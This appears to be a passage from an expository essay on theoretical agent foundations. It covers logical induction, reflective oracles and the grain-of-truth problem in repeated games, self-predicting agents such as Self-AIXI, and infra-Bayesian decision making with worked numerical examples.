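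A trader could also ignore the exact price and buy one share every day. It gains about 20 cents whenever Mₙ is true and loses about 80 cents whenever it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences so far keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8. If exactly 80 of 100 sentences are true, the trader gains 80 × $0.20 = $16 and loses 20 × $0.80 = $16. The trader can't do better by choosing its days, because no quickly computable rule picks out the days when the price will be slightly too low.

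Someone who could read the exact price and then trade a whole share at it would gain at least 20 cents from Ann every day, by buying whenever the price was below 0.8 and selling otherwise. The criterion excludes this strategy because it is discontinuous. It has to exclude it, because the strategy would beat Ann at any price. Ann is therefore protected only if her opponents can't respond to arbitrarily small differences in her credences. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that this restriction is a general way for agents with limited time to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. The restriction is reasonable for traders whose orders help to determine the price, but less reasonable for a bookmaker who can look up the price after it is set.

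The value 0.8 is also temporary. Ann can't settle Mₙ on day *n*, but she can eventually calculate what her price was that day, and her credence in Mₙ then moves to 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The probabilistic liar in the 2013 framework has no date, so the agent's credence in it stays at 0.5 permanently.

### Trusting later credences

Ann also forms expectations about what she will believe after more computation. Her current credence provably approaches her expectation of her later credence. If she can predict that she will give φₙ a credence of 0.9 on some later day, she learns to give it 0.9 now. Ordinary probability theory has the same rule for new evidence. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of Miss Scarlet's guilt should be convinced already. Ann's credences change because she has computed for longer, even without new evidence.

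The self-trust theorem implies, roughly, that if Ann supposes her later credence in φₙ will be above *p*, her present credence in φₙ on that supposition is at least *p*, up to an error that vanishes as *n* grows. Suppose she now gives φₙ a credence of 0.2 and thinks there is a 10% chance that her later credence will be above 0.95. She must then give a credence of at least about 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 to the possibility that her later credence is above 0.95 and φₙ is true.

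The exact theorem replaces "above *p*" with a gradual switch, a number that is 0 if the later credence is *p* or less and rises steadily to 1 as the credence increases to slightly above *p*. Without the switch, the theorem would be false for a sentence that is true exactly if Ann's later credence in it is below 0.5. If she supposes that this credence will be at least 0.5, the sentence is false, and her credence on that supposition should be close to 0. If she supposes only that it will be extremely close to 0.5, her credence in the sentence is about 0.5. She therefore trusts her later credences in general and can still see that they will be wrong about a paradoxical sentence.

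By Löb's theorem, an agent that reasons by proof can have this kind of trust only about sentences it already believes. In the example above, Ann gives a probability of at most about 0.05 to φₙ being false while her later credence in φₙ is clearly above 0.95. She is therefore at least about 95% sure that if she comes to believe φₙ that strongly, it is true, although her current credence in φₙ is only 0.2.

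Applying Löb's proof to a false sentence such as "0 = 1" shows where it breaks down. The proof would use a sentence Sₙ equivalent to "if Ann's credence in Sₙ on day *n* is above 0.95, then 0 = 1". Ann would come to believe Sₙ, notice that she believes it, and conclude that 0 = 1. But 0 = 1 is false, so Sₙ is true exactly if her credence in it on day *n* is at most 0.95. This makes Sₙ another liar sentence, and her credence in it settles at 0.95. That is too close to the threshold for her to be confident that her credence is above it, so she never concludes that 0 = 1.

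Gödel's limits also remain. Ann never becomes certain that Peano Arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length, because the axioms neither prove nor refute this claim, and her credence in any such claim converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, her credence on day *n* that Peano Arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as *n* grows. A naive agent that assumed every theory was consistent until someone refuted it would do as well on this test, but Ann also learns to distrust inconsistent theories that a fast program can list, often long before anyone could find the contradictions.

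Her credences therefore violate Gaifman's condition, as the 2013 agent's do, but this violation doesn't depend on a self-referential sentence. Any computable method that is coherent in the limit violates the condition.

### Bad prices, slow computation and no theory of action

All of these guarantees are about the long run. On day 17, Ann might give ψ a credence of 0.01 and "φ and ψ" a credence of 0.12. Dividing the second by the first to find the probability of φ given ψ yields 1,200%. She would still be a logical inductor, even if somebody replaced her credences on any finite number of days with arbitrary values.

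No one can work out in general how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could calculate, for each theorem and each fraction ε, a day after which Ann's price for the theorem stays above 1 − ε. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is ever at or below 1 − ε after the day calculated for that ε. The search would find a proof of every theorem. Every other sentence would eventually fail the price check, because its price converges to something below 1. This procedure would decide which sentences Peano Arithmetic proves, which no program can do.

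The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying every possible set of fractions, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". They present it as a theoretical counterpart to Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting observations, which is uncomputable but has inspired practical ways of combining predictors. They suggest testing whether a small collection of simple traders, with prices found by standard approximation methods, would do well in a limited domain. In their 2017 paper, they add that the algorithm's updates to its credences are not very transparent, so even a usable version might reveal little about how to reason from one mathematical fact to another.

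An agent with good credences still needs a way to decide what to do and what to think about. Nobody can tell Ann to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, because the algorithm spreads its effort over every pattern that any trader might find. If Ann is a deterministic program that must choose between two actions, she also needs to consider what would happen if she took each of them. Once she can prove that she will take the first, her credence that she will take the second goes to 0, and the theorems no longer ensure that her credences about what would happen if she took the second are sensible. The 2016 paper leaves this problem open.

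Levine introduces logical induction as one way to address a weakness of FairBot. FairBot acts only on proofs, so it treats near-certainty without a proof the same as complete ignorance. An agent with Ann's credences could distinguish the two, but it would still need a rule for how sure it must be before it cooperates.

If Bob is a logical inductor too, Ann can learn about his prices as she learns about the output of any other program. If his price for the *n*th sentence in some sequence is always below 0.8, she comes to expect this by day *n*, even if she can't calculate the price by then. But if each of them acts on predictions of the other's actions, each has to predict something that depends on how the other turns credences into choices. The criterion doesn't specify a rule for doing this, so it doesn't determine whether their play converges or what it converges to. *Embedded Universal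 Predictive Intelligence* (2025) brings several agents into one framework by applying a fixed-point argument to a predictor and an idealised device it consults.

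## Programs that predict themselves and one another: reflective oracles

Suppose Ann and Bob play the same game repeatedly. Each starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the other might be using, updates it after every round, and plays a best response to the updated beliefs. Each player's way of playing is itself a strategy, so the other's prior should give it positive probability. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same class.

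Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 why such a class would be useful. They studied repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see all earlier moves. If each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do, play eventually looks almost exactly like an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

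Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of strategies that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this version of the game, each player earns 3/4 in a round if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other player earns 0. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed round, if it has one, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever Ann believes about which of these strategies Bob is using, her best response is also in the class, because she only has to decide when to start defecting.

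If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the class no longer always contains a player's best response. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob will defect from round 10 onward and a 20% chance that he is playing tit-for-tat. If he defects in round 10, she gains 1/4 by defecting too. If he is playing tit-for-tat and she defects only in round 10, she earns 1 in that round and 0 in the next, when he retaliates, instead of 3/4 in each, so she loses 1/2. The expected gain of 0.2 exceeds the expected loss of 0.1, so she should defect. But if Bob cooperates in round 10, she knows that he is playing tit-for-tat, and she should go back to cooperating if she cares enough about later rounds. No strategy in the class defects before the other player does and then returns to cooperation, so her best response is outside it.

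Much larger classes fail for other reasons. No prior can give every strategy positive probability, because there are uncountably many. The computable strategies are countable, but no program can carry out the Bayesian calculation over all of them. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same problem for agents that only predict. An oracle is an idealised device that answers questions no program can answer. If every hypothesis can consult a deterministic oracle, the problem remains, because the best predictor for this larger class needs a stronger oracle, and the best predictor for the class that uses the stronger oracle needs one that is stronger still.

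### Two impossibility results

Some theorems suggested that no interesting class could exist. According to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in many repeated games a class cannot meet four conditions at once:

1. The players learn to predict each other.
2. The class still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of two moves.
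3. For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
4. Each player always has an approximate best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 theorem is about games in which each payoff has been changed by a tiny random amount. In Matching Pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Ann has a reason to randomise only if she believes both moves are exactly equally good, and the random changes make the probability of this zero. So she and Bob both play deterministically. Then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them can predict the other's next move and doesn't take advantage of it.

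### A device that may answer at random

If Ann's program predicts Bob's by running it, and Bob's program predicts Ann's the same way, neither ever finishes. An oracle that decides whether ordinary programs halt would not help, because it cannot, in general, answer questions about programs that consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that can answer questions about such programs.

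The programs in question take a history, such as the moves so far, may flip coins, and output 0 or 1. A query consists of a program T, a history x and a fraction p, and asks whether T outputs 1 on x with probability above p. An oracle is reflective if, for every T and x, there is a number q such that

P(T outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0),

and the oracle answers yes whenever p is below q and no whenever p is above q. If p equals q exactly, it may answer at random, with any odds. Each query gets a fresh answer, independent of earlier ones. T may consult the same oracle, so the probabilities in the formula depend on the answers that the formula constrains.

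If T always produces an output, both ends of the range are equal, and q is the probability that T outputs 1. The range is wider only if T might run forever. For example, if T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, q can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether q, the probability that the program itself outputs 1, is above 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes, so the program would always output 0 and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no, and q would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle must answer yes with probability 1/2.

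How often the oracle answers yes depends on the program. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's chance of outputting 1 is above 0.8, and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. That chance must be 0.8, so the oracle must answer yes 20% of the time. Another program might ask twice whether its chance of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and output 1 only if both answers are no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, this program outputs 1 with probability (1 − r)². That must equal 1/2, so r is about 0.29.

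When a program does what the oracle predicts, the oracle can consistently answer in more than one way. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will probably output 1, and outputs 1 exactly when the answer is yes. The oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or answer yes half the time. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about such programs.

A program can find q to any desired precision by querying one threshold after another, halving the remaining range each time. But no general procedure lets it determine whether q is exactly 1/2. Logical inductors and the 2013 reflection principle leave the same kind of gap at the boundary, and in all three cases the gap prevents the liar from causing a contradiction.

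### Why reflective oracles exist

The general existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, like the proof of the 2013 reflection principle. A candidate oracle lists an answer probability for every query and a value for every program, meant to be the probability that it outputs 1. Each candidate determines a set of requirements:

- A program that is about to output 1 has value 1, and one that is about to output 0 has value 0.
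- A program that is about to flip a coin has the average value of the two programs it might turn into.
- A program that is about to consult the oracle has the same kind of average, weighted by the candidate's answer probabilities.
- The answer to a query is yes if the program's value is above the threshold, no if it is below, and unrestricted if they are equal.

The freedom in the last rule prevents the jumps that would keep the theorem from applying. The theorem therefore guarantees that there is a reflective oracle, a candidate that meets the requirements that the candidate itself determines.

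Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof for finite sets of queries that refer only to one another, if each program makes a limited number of queries. They turn the queries into a game in which each query has a player who chooses yes or no. The payoff for yes is the probability that the program outputs 1, and the payoff for no is the threshold, so the player prefers the correct answer and is indifferent when the two payoffs are equal. If a program makes several queries, further players supply independent copies of the answers. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, and the oracle answers yes to each query with the probability that the query's player chooses yes in that equilibrium.

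Neither proof gives a way to compute an oracle for all queries. Leike and colleagues compute one in the limit by building larger and larger tables. The table at stage *k* covers the first *k* queries and gives each an answer probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. A program can check a table by running the programs in its queries for *k* steps and looking for answers that are already wrong. It then extends the table to the next query, and goes back to an earlier stage if no extension passes the check. Some sequence of tables can be extended forever because a reflective oracle exists. Each stage also has only finitely many tables to try, so the program's choice at every stage eventually stops changing. The resulting oracle is therefore limit computable.

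No program can use such an oracle to decide in general whether other programs halt. A program that could do so could also calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes to a question about the program's own output, accurately enough to tell 0 from 1, and then output the opposite. Its output would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to answer with certainty, and the answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction because its random answers carry too little information to decide halting.

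### Matching Pennies without a coin to flip

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to define agents that maximise expected utility. Ann does not simulate Bob. She writes a small comparison program that plays out both of her moves against him and outputs 1 with probability

(utility of heads − utility of tails + 1) / 2.

On average, this is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. She asks the oracle whether the comparison program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes.

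In Matching Pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that Ann and Bob play heads. Ann wins with probability b if she plays heads and 1 − b if she plays tails, so her comparison program outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b. She plays heads if b is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. Bob's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a, so he plays heads if a is below 1/2 and tails if it is above. If a were above 1/2, Bob would always play tails, so Ann would always play tails and a would be 0, which is a contradiction. The other cases where a or b differs from 1/2 fail in the same way, leaving only a = b = 1/2. Each player only asks the oracle which move is better, and the oracle answers at random because the two moves are equally good.

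In every finite game with rational payoffs, the agents' moves form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries, and every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some oracle. If Ann and Bob both win whenever they choose the same side of a coin, for example, one oracle makes them both choose heads and another makes them both choose tails. The oracle therefore settles in advance which equilibrium the players expect, something game theorists usually leave to convention or luck. The theory also doesn't need to treat players as special objects, because Ann can treat Bob as another part of her environment that the oracle can answer questions about.

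### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues extended this from single moves to long sequences of moves. They fix one reflective oracle and consider the class of everything that programs with access to it can compute. Some of these programs may never produce an output, but the oracle's value q turns each of them into a set of probabilities that sum to 1. Listing the programs therefore lists the whole class, but the computable probability distributions can't be listed this way.

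A Bayesian agent over this class is itself in the class. A program with access to the oracle can compute probabilities that give every hypothesis in the class some weight, but this requires querying the oracle about the program's own earlier predictions. The agent then uses another query to compare the expected value of two moves, as in Matching Pennies, and chooses between them according to the answer. The agent's strategy is therefore in the class, and any other agent of the same kind gives it positive probability. A deterministic best response also always exists, but it is usually not in the class, because a program can't reliably detect exact ties.

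Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the 2016 paper's three authors, write that it did not correctly state or fully prove a solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, and they supply one. In any computable repeated game with known payoffs, Bayesian players who share the oracle eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. The result describes play in the long run, not at the start. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has seen an opponent choose rock in most earlier games should begin with paper, whatever the equilibrium is.

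Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this solution because the class of strategies violates his third condition. With all the programs in a numbered list, a strategy can query the oracle in round *t* about what program *t* will do, then make the other move. Every deterministic strategy in the class is program *t* for some *t*, so in round *t* it makes a move to which the querying strategy gives probability zero.

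Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the class is countable, so it can't include payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers. Wyeth and colleagues add that Foster and Young's argument would fail here anyway, because Ann's forecast of Bob includes programs that may never halt, and the oracle can complete their predictions so that her two moves are exactly equally good. This reply is correct, but it shows how much the result depends on the oracle, which produces by construction the exact ties that Foster and Young considered infinitely unlikely.

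Agents that converge to an equilibrium may still get a poor outcome. Always defecting is an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, notes that its convergence theorem does not imply that two learning agents will come to cooperate. Whether they do depends on their priors and on chance.

### When the players don't know the game

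If Ann and Bob also have to learn what game they are playing, a grain of truth does not guarantee that they will learn to play well. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows this with a version of Matching Pennies in which neither player knows the rules or even that another player exists. Suppose Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while Bob always plays heads. She wins two rounds in every three, and he wins the other. Ann could win every round by always playing heads, and Bob could do better by playing tails whenever she is about to play heads. But suppose each player's prior gives a very high probability to losing forever after any departure from the current pattern. Then neither tries anything else, so neither finds out that this fear is unfounded, even though both give positive probability to the truth and correctly predict what they see.

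Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then picks again. It will sometimes pick a hypothesis on which the feared punishment doesn't exist, and so learn what happens. If all players do this, then in any computable game the probability that any given player's strategy is an approximate best response approaches 1. The players don't need to know at the start that they have opponents. Some suitable strategies are limit computable.

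The theorem requires each player to keep taking risks that may seem unwise given its own beliefs. In a world where one wrong move is fatal, a player that explores this way may make that move. The players also learn only about situations that arise, so their strategies need not be good responses to moves that nobody makes.

### Agents that forecast their own actions

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, plans by assuming that it will choose the best available action at every later step. In a 2023 paper, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that chooses only its current action and predicts its later ones. It makes these predictions by Bayesian inference from its past actions.

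For example, Ann might pay $10 today for a course that will earn her $30 if she studies tomorrow. If studying would be the best choice tomorrow, a planner like AIXI assumes she will study, so it buys the course. If Ann's record suggests only a 20% chance she will study, a self-predicting agent expects the course to earn $6, so it declines. This agent predicts its own future actions from evidence, unlike the agents in the universal type space, who are certain of their own types.

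Self-AIXI needs a hypothesis class that contains its own strategy. Catt and colleagues assumed that such a class exists but did not construct one. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the reflective-oracle class is one, even when the environment can also use the oracle. They do not prove that the agent's behaviour becomes optimal. Catt and colleagues' argument for optimality relies on a further technical condition, which nobody has yet shown to hold for any such class.

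*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes the boundary between agent and environment. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe. The prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and two agents that run similar programs can be described more briefly than two unrelated ones. So even before it has observed anything, the agent's beliefs link its own behaviour to that of other agents, and learning about itself can teach it about them.

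This link can change what the agent does. Suppose Ann plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, and thinks that Bob will make the same move as she does with probability s. If she cooperates, her expected payoff is 3s/4. If she defects, it is s/4 + (1 − s), or 1 − 3s/4. Cooperating is better if s is above 2/3. If Bob is an exact copy of her, s is 1. Evidential decision theory compares actions in this way, treating each as evidence about what others will do. Causal decision theory holds Bob's move fixed, so defecting earns Ann 1/4 more whichever move he makes. Fallenstein and colleagues built their agents on causal decision theory, which is why those agents reach ordinary Nash equilibria.

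The paper proves that if its agents have a grain of truth, they converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. It uses reflective oracles to build a class that includes all computable universes and gives the agents their grain of truth. The equilibrium is subjective because an agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take may be wrong. If Ann always defects, she only sees how Bob behaves when she defects, so her belief about what he would do if she cooperated may stay wrong.

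### Learning a rule that covers only some of the data

A hypothesis in this class gives probabilities for everything the agent will observe. An agent could often know something useful without knowing that much. Kusum's example is a sequence of zeros and ones in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. The repetition rule is an incomplete model because it constrains only half of the bits.

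Solomonoff's method of prediction can fail to learn this rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that someone who knows its forecasts can choose the free bits so that the method never becomes reliably confident about the copied ones. Kusum proves that the corresponding predictor for the reflective-oracle class always learns the rule, however the free bits are chosen.

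The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that combines the rule with the predictor's own forecasts. The hypothesis follows the rule for the copied bits, giving them probability 1, and uses the predictor's forecasts for the free bits. Anything computable from those forecasts is in the predictor's class of hypotheses, so the predictor gives this hypothesis some weight. Suppose the weight guarantees that the predictor gives every sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The two agree about the free bits, so the product of the predictor's probabilities for the copied bits can never fall below 1/1000. Since 0.9⁶⁶ is less than 1/1000, the predictor can give a copied bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 65 times. This argument fails for Solomonoff's ordinary predictor because hypotheses built from its forecasts need not be in its class.

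Kusum extends the result to rules that give only a range for the next probability, such as "between 0.6 and 0.8 after two zeros". If the true process obeys the rule, the predictor's forecasts almost surely approach the permitted range, and the total expected squared error has a bound that depends on the length of the rule's description. In infra-Bayesianism, such incomplete models are themselves the agent's hypotheses. The range's limits must be computable, so the result covers many partial regularities but not all of them.

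Kusum also asks whether one predictor's forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in its class. Giving each hypothesis some weight does not ensure this. Two predictors can assign every finite sequence probabilities within a factor of two of each other, even though some hypothesis can be computed from only one of them. Kusum therefore constructs a predictor whose forecasts encode the whole class. After each history consisting of some number of ones followed by a zero, its forecast is 1/3 + p/3, where p is one probability from one hypothesis. If p is 0.6, the forecast is about 0.533, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers 0.6.

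Any sequence begins with at most one of these histories, so the encoding changes at most one forecast and lowers the probability of a sequence by at most a factor of three. The hypotheses computable from this predictor's forecasts are exactly those in the class. Whether this is also true of the standard predictor is still open. The encoding is artificial, and reading off a hypothesis requires forecasts after histories that never happened. But the theorem shows that a single member of the class can describe every member, including itself.

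### One oracle for everyone

The class is universal in the sense that each agent in it assigns positive probability to a hypothesis for every strategy and environment that programs with the oracle can compute, including itself and other agents of the same kind. Reasoning about these agents doesn't require a stronger agent, whereas with deterministic oracles each class needed a predictor from outside it.

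This class is much smaller than the universal type space. The universal type space includes uncountably many types, one for every credence in heads from 0 to 1, while the class has only as many members as there are programs, which is countably many. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle makes them all computable. A modeller can therefore choose an oracle that accommodates any one missing distribution, but that oracle will always leave others out.

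The agents must also use the same oracle. Suppose Ann and Bob win if they choose the same side of a coin, but Ann's oracle is one on which everyone chooses heads and Bob's is one on which everyone chooses tails. Ann plays heads and Bob plays tails, each certain that the other will match, so they lose. Both oracles are reflective, but each describes an opponent who consults that same oracle, and the actual opponent consults a different one. If they play again, Ann can learn a pattern as simple as "always tails". But Bob's oracle may also let him follow strategies that Ann cannot compute with hers, and then her prior has no grain of truth.

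Wyeth and colleagues consider this assumption critical. They find it hard to justify for people, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. It is easier to accept for an agent that predicts itself, since the agent can consult the same oracle when it makes the forecast and when it later acts. The outside world doesn't have to contain an oracle, because every computable environment is in the class whichever oracle the agent uses.

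## Agents that know their model is incomplete

Agents with reflective oracles can include one another among their hypotheses, but only if they all use the same oracle. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls this arrangement "very fragile". She and Alexander Appel developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, first set out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In this framework, an agent's hypotheses describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

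Kosoy gives two reasons why an agent can't have an exact model of a world that contains it. First, if someone tells the agent what it will do, it may do the opposite. Second, an agent that compares many hypotheses needs more computation than any one of them, so it can't use a hypothesis that simulates the whole agent. The second problem also arises when agents model each other. If Ann can simulate a simpler Bob, Bob usually can't simulate Ann.

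### Sets of probabilities

In the simplest version of the theory, a hypothesis is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set contains the limits of its members. If the only question is whether it will rain, such a set is an interval, such as all chances of rain from 0.3 to 0.6. Statisticians and economists already used these sets under the name "imprecise probability". They use the term "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, for uncertainty without probabilities.

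With only this interval, Ann has no single credence in rain. If she were instead undecided about which number in the interval was right, and spread her credence evenly over it, her credence in rain would be 0.45, and she would bet accordingly.

Kosoy's example is an endless sequence in which every second bit is 0, which resembles Kusum's sequence of copied and free bits. The matching set contains every distribution that gives this pattern probability 1, whatever probabilities it gives the other bits. If Ann averaged these distributions, she would get a single distribution that also predicts the other bits, and those predictions might be badly wrong if the bits follow no computable pattern.

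### Choosing by the worst case

A set of distributions gives an action a range of expected values, so the agent needs a rule for comparing ranges. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses the lowest value in each range, so the agent chooses the action whose worst-case expected value is highest.

Suppose a ticket on rain pays 1 if it rains, a ticket against rain pays 1 if it doesn't, and each costs 0.4.

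| Ann buys | Expected gain if the chance of rain is 0.3 | Expected gain if it is 0.6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket on rain | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| A ticket against rain | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann would rather buy nothing than a ticket on rain, and she is indifferent between buying nothing and a ticket against rain. But she would gladly buy both. If she assigned rain a single probability, she would value the pair at the sum of the two tickets' separate values. She values the pair more than that because each ticket has its best outcome when the other has its worst.

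### Updating without abandoning the plan

This preference for hedging causes trouble when the agent learns something. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Bob will draw one ball. Ann wins $1 if it is yellow. She also names either red or black, and wins $1 if the ball is that colour. If she names black, her chance of winning is exactly 2/3. If she names red, it could be as low as 1/3. So she plans to name black.

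Bob draws a ball, tells her it isn't yellow, and lets her reconsider. If she updates each distribution in her set by Bayes' rule, the chance of black now ranges from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of red from 1/3 to 1. She would switch to red, even though her plan already covered this case.

Kosoy and Appel prevent this by adding two numbers to each distribution, a weight λ and an offset b. The value of a payoff is then λ times its expected value, plus b. After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of each distribution that fits what it saw, and adds to b whatever it expected to earn in the cases it can now exclude. (It then rescales the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1.) In the urn, the offset is the amount Ann expected to win from yellow:

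| Other 60 balls | Offset from yellow | Total if she names red | Total if she names black |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 0 | 0 + 1/3 = 1/3 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
| All yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 |

The worst case is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, so Ann keeps to her plan. If the set has only one member, the offset raises every option equally and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* with a program whose choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent in four simple tests.

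The offset depends on what Ann wanted and on what she would have done in cases that didn't happen. Her updated state therefore no longer describes only her beliefs about the world. If she had cared about something other than money, the same news from Bob would have left her in a different state.

### What the agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy study an agent that doesn't know at the start which of its hypotheses are true. In each round it chooses an action and makes an observation, and the two together determine a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over observations for each action, and it is true if the actual distribution is always in the set for the action taken. The distribution may change from round to round within these limits, and it may depend on anything the agent has done. Several hypotheses can be true at once, such as "the chance of rain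 is between 0.3 and 0.6" and "it is between 0.5 and 0.6".

An agent's regret for a true hypothesis is the best worst-case value multiplied by the number of rounds, minus the total reward the agent earns. If that value is 0.2 and the agent earns 150 in 1,000 rounds, its regret is 50. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than the number of rounds raised to a fixed power below 1, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. Appel and Kosoy give a measure of how much reward an agent may lose while it can't yet tell hypotheses apart. The class is learnable if this measure falls fast enough as the agent's forecasts improve and if good enough forecasts are available. If the measure falls too slowly, no algorithm can learn the class.

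The forecasts come from a prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy take partly from the work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's forecasts stray outside that hypothesis's sets. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts kept violating a true hypothesis, its bettor would end up with more than all the money, which is impossible. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total error relative to a true one stays below about 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. (The error in any one round is at most 1.)

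Another bettor profits when the forecasts are too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis that an action earns at least 0.7 is true, and the action earns 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but overestimates the reward, so the hypothesis's own bettor wouldn't correct it.

Appel and Kosoy prove that, in tasks with finitely many states and actions repeated over many episodes, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as the two-thirds power of that number. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well.

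### Environments that predict the agent

A set can be correct even when every definite forecast would be wrong. Suppose Bob reads Ann's forecast of which hand he will raise, then raises the other one. Ann can use a set that allows either hand and still learn, for instance, that he always responds within a minute. The set is correct however Bob reacts, but she can't use it to predict which hand he will raise.

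Kosoy makes a stronger claim for agents whose choices someone can predict. In Newcomb's problem, Ann may take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Kosoy's hypothesis does not specify the prediction, but it assigns infinite reward if the prediction is false.

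| Ann takes | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closed box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The prediction is always right in the worst case, so Ann takes only the closed box. She never sees an infinite reward, and nothing she observes contradicts the hypothesis. In a later version, a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set counts as infinite, so Ann makes the same choice for a less artificial reason.

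This method fails if the closed box is transparent and its contents depend on what Ann would do if she saw it full. Suppose she would then take only that box, but the predictor wrongly expects her to take both and leaves it empty. She never sees it full, so the prediction is never tested and the mistake remains a possible worst case. The framework therefore requires that outcomes not depend on what the agent would do in situations with probability zero. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction by Brittany Gelb, calls this condition pseudocausality. If the box is sometimes full by accident, the prediction can be tested and the method works again. An agent can produce a similar effect by occasionally acting at random, though Kosoy finds this solution "a little hacky".

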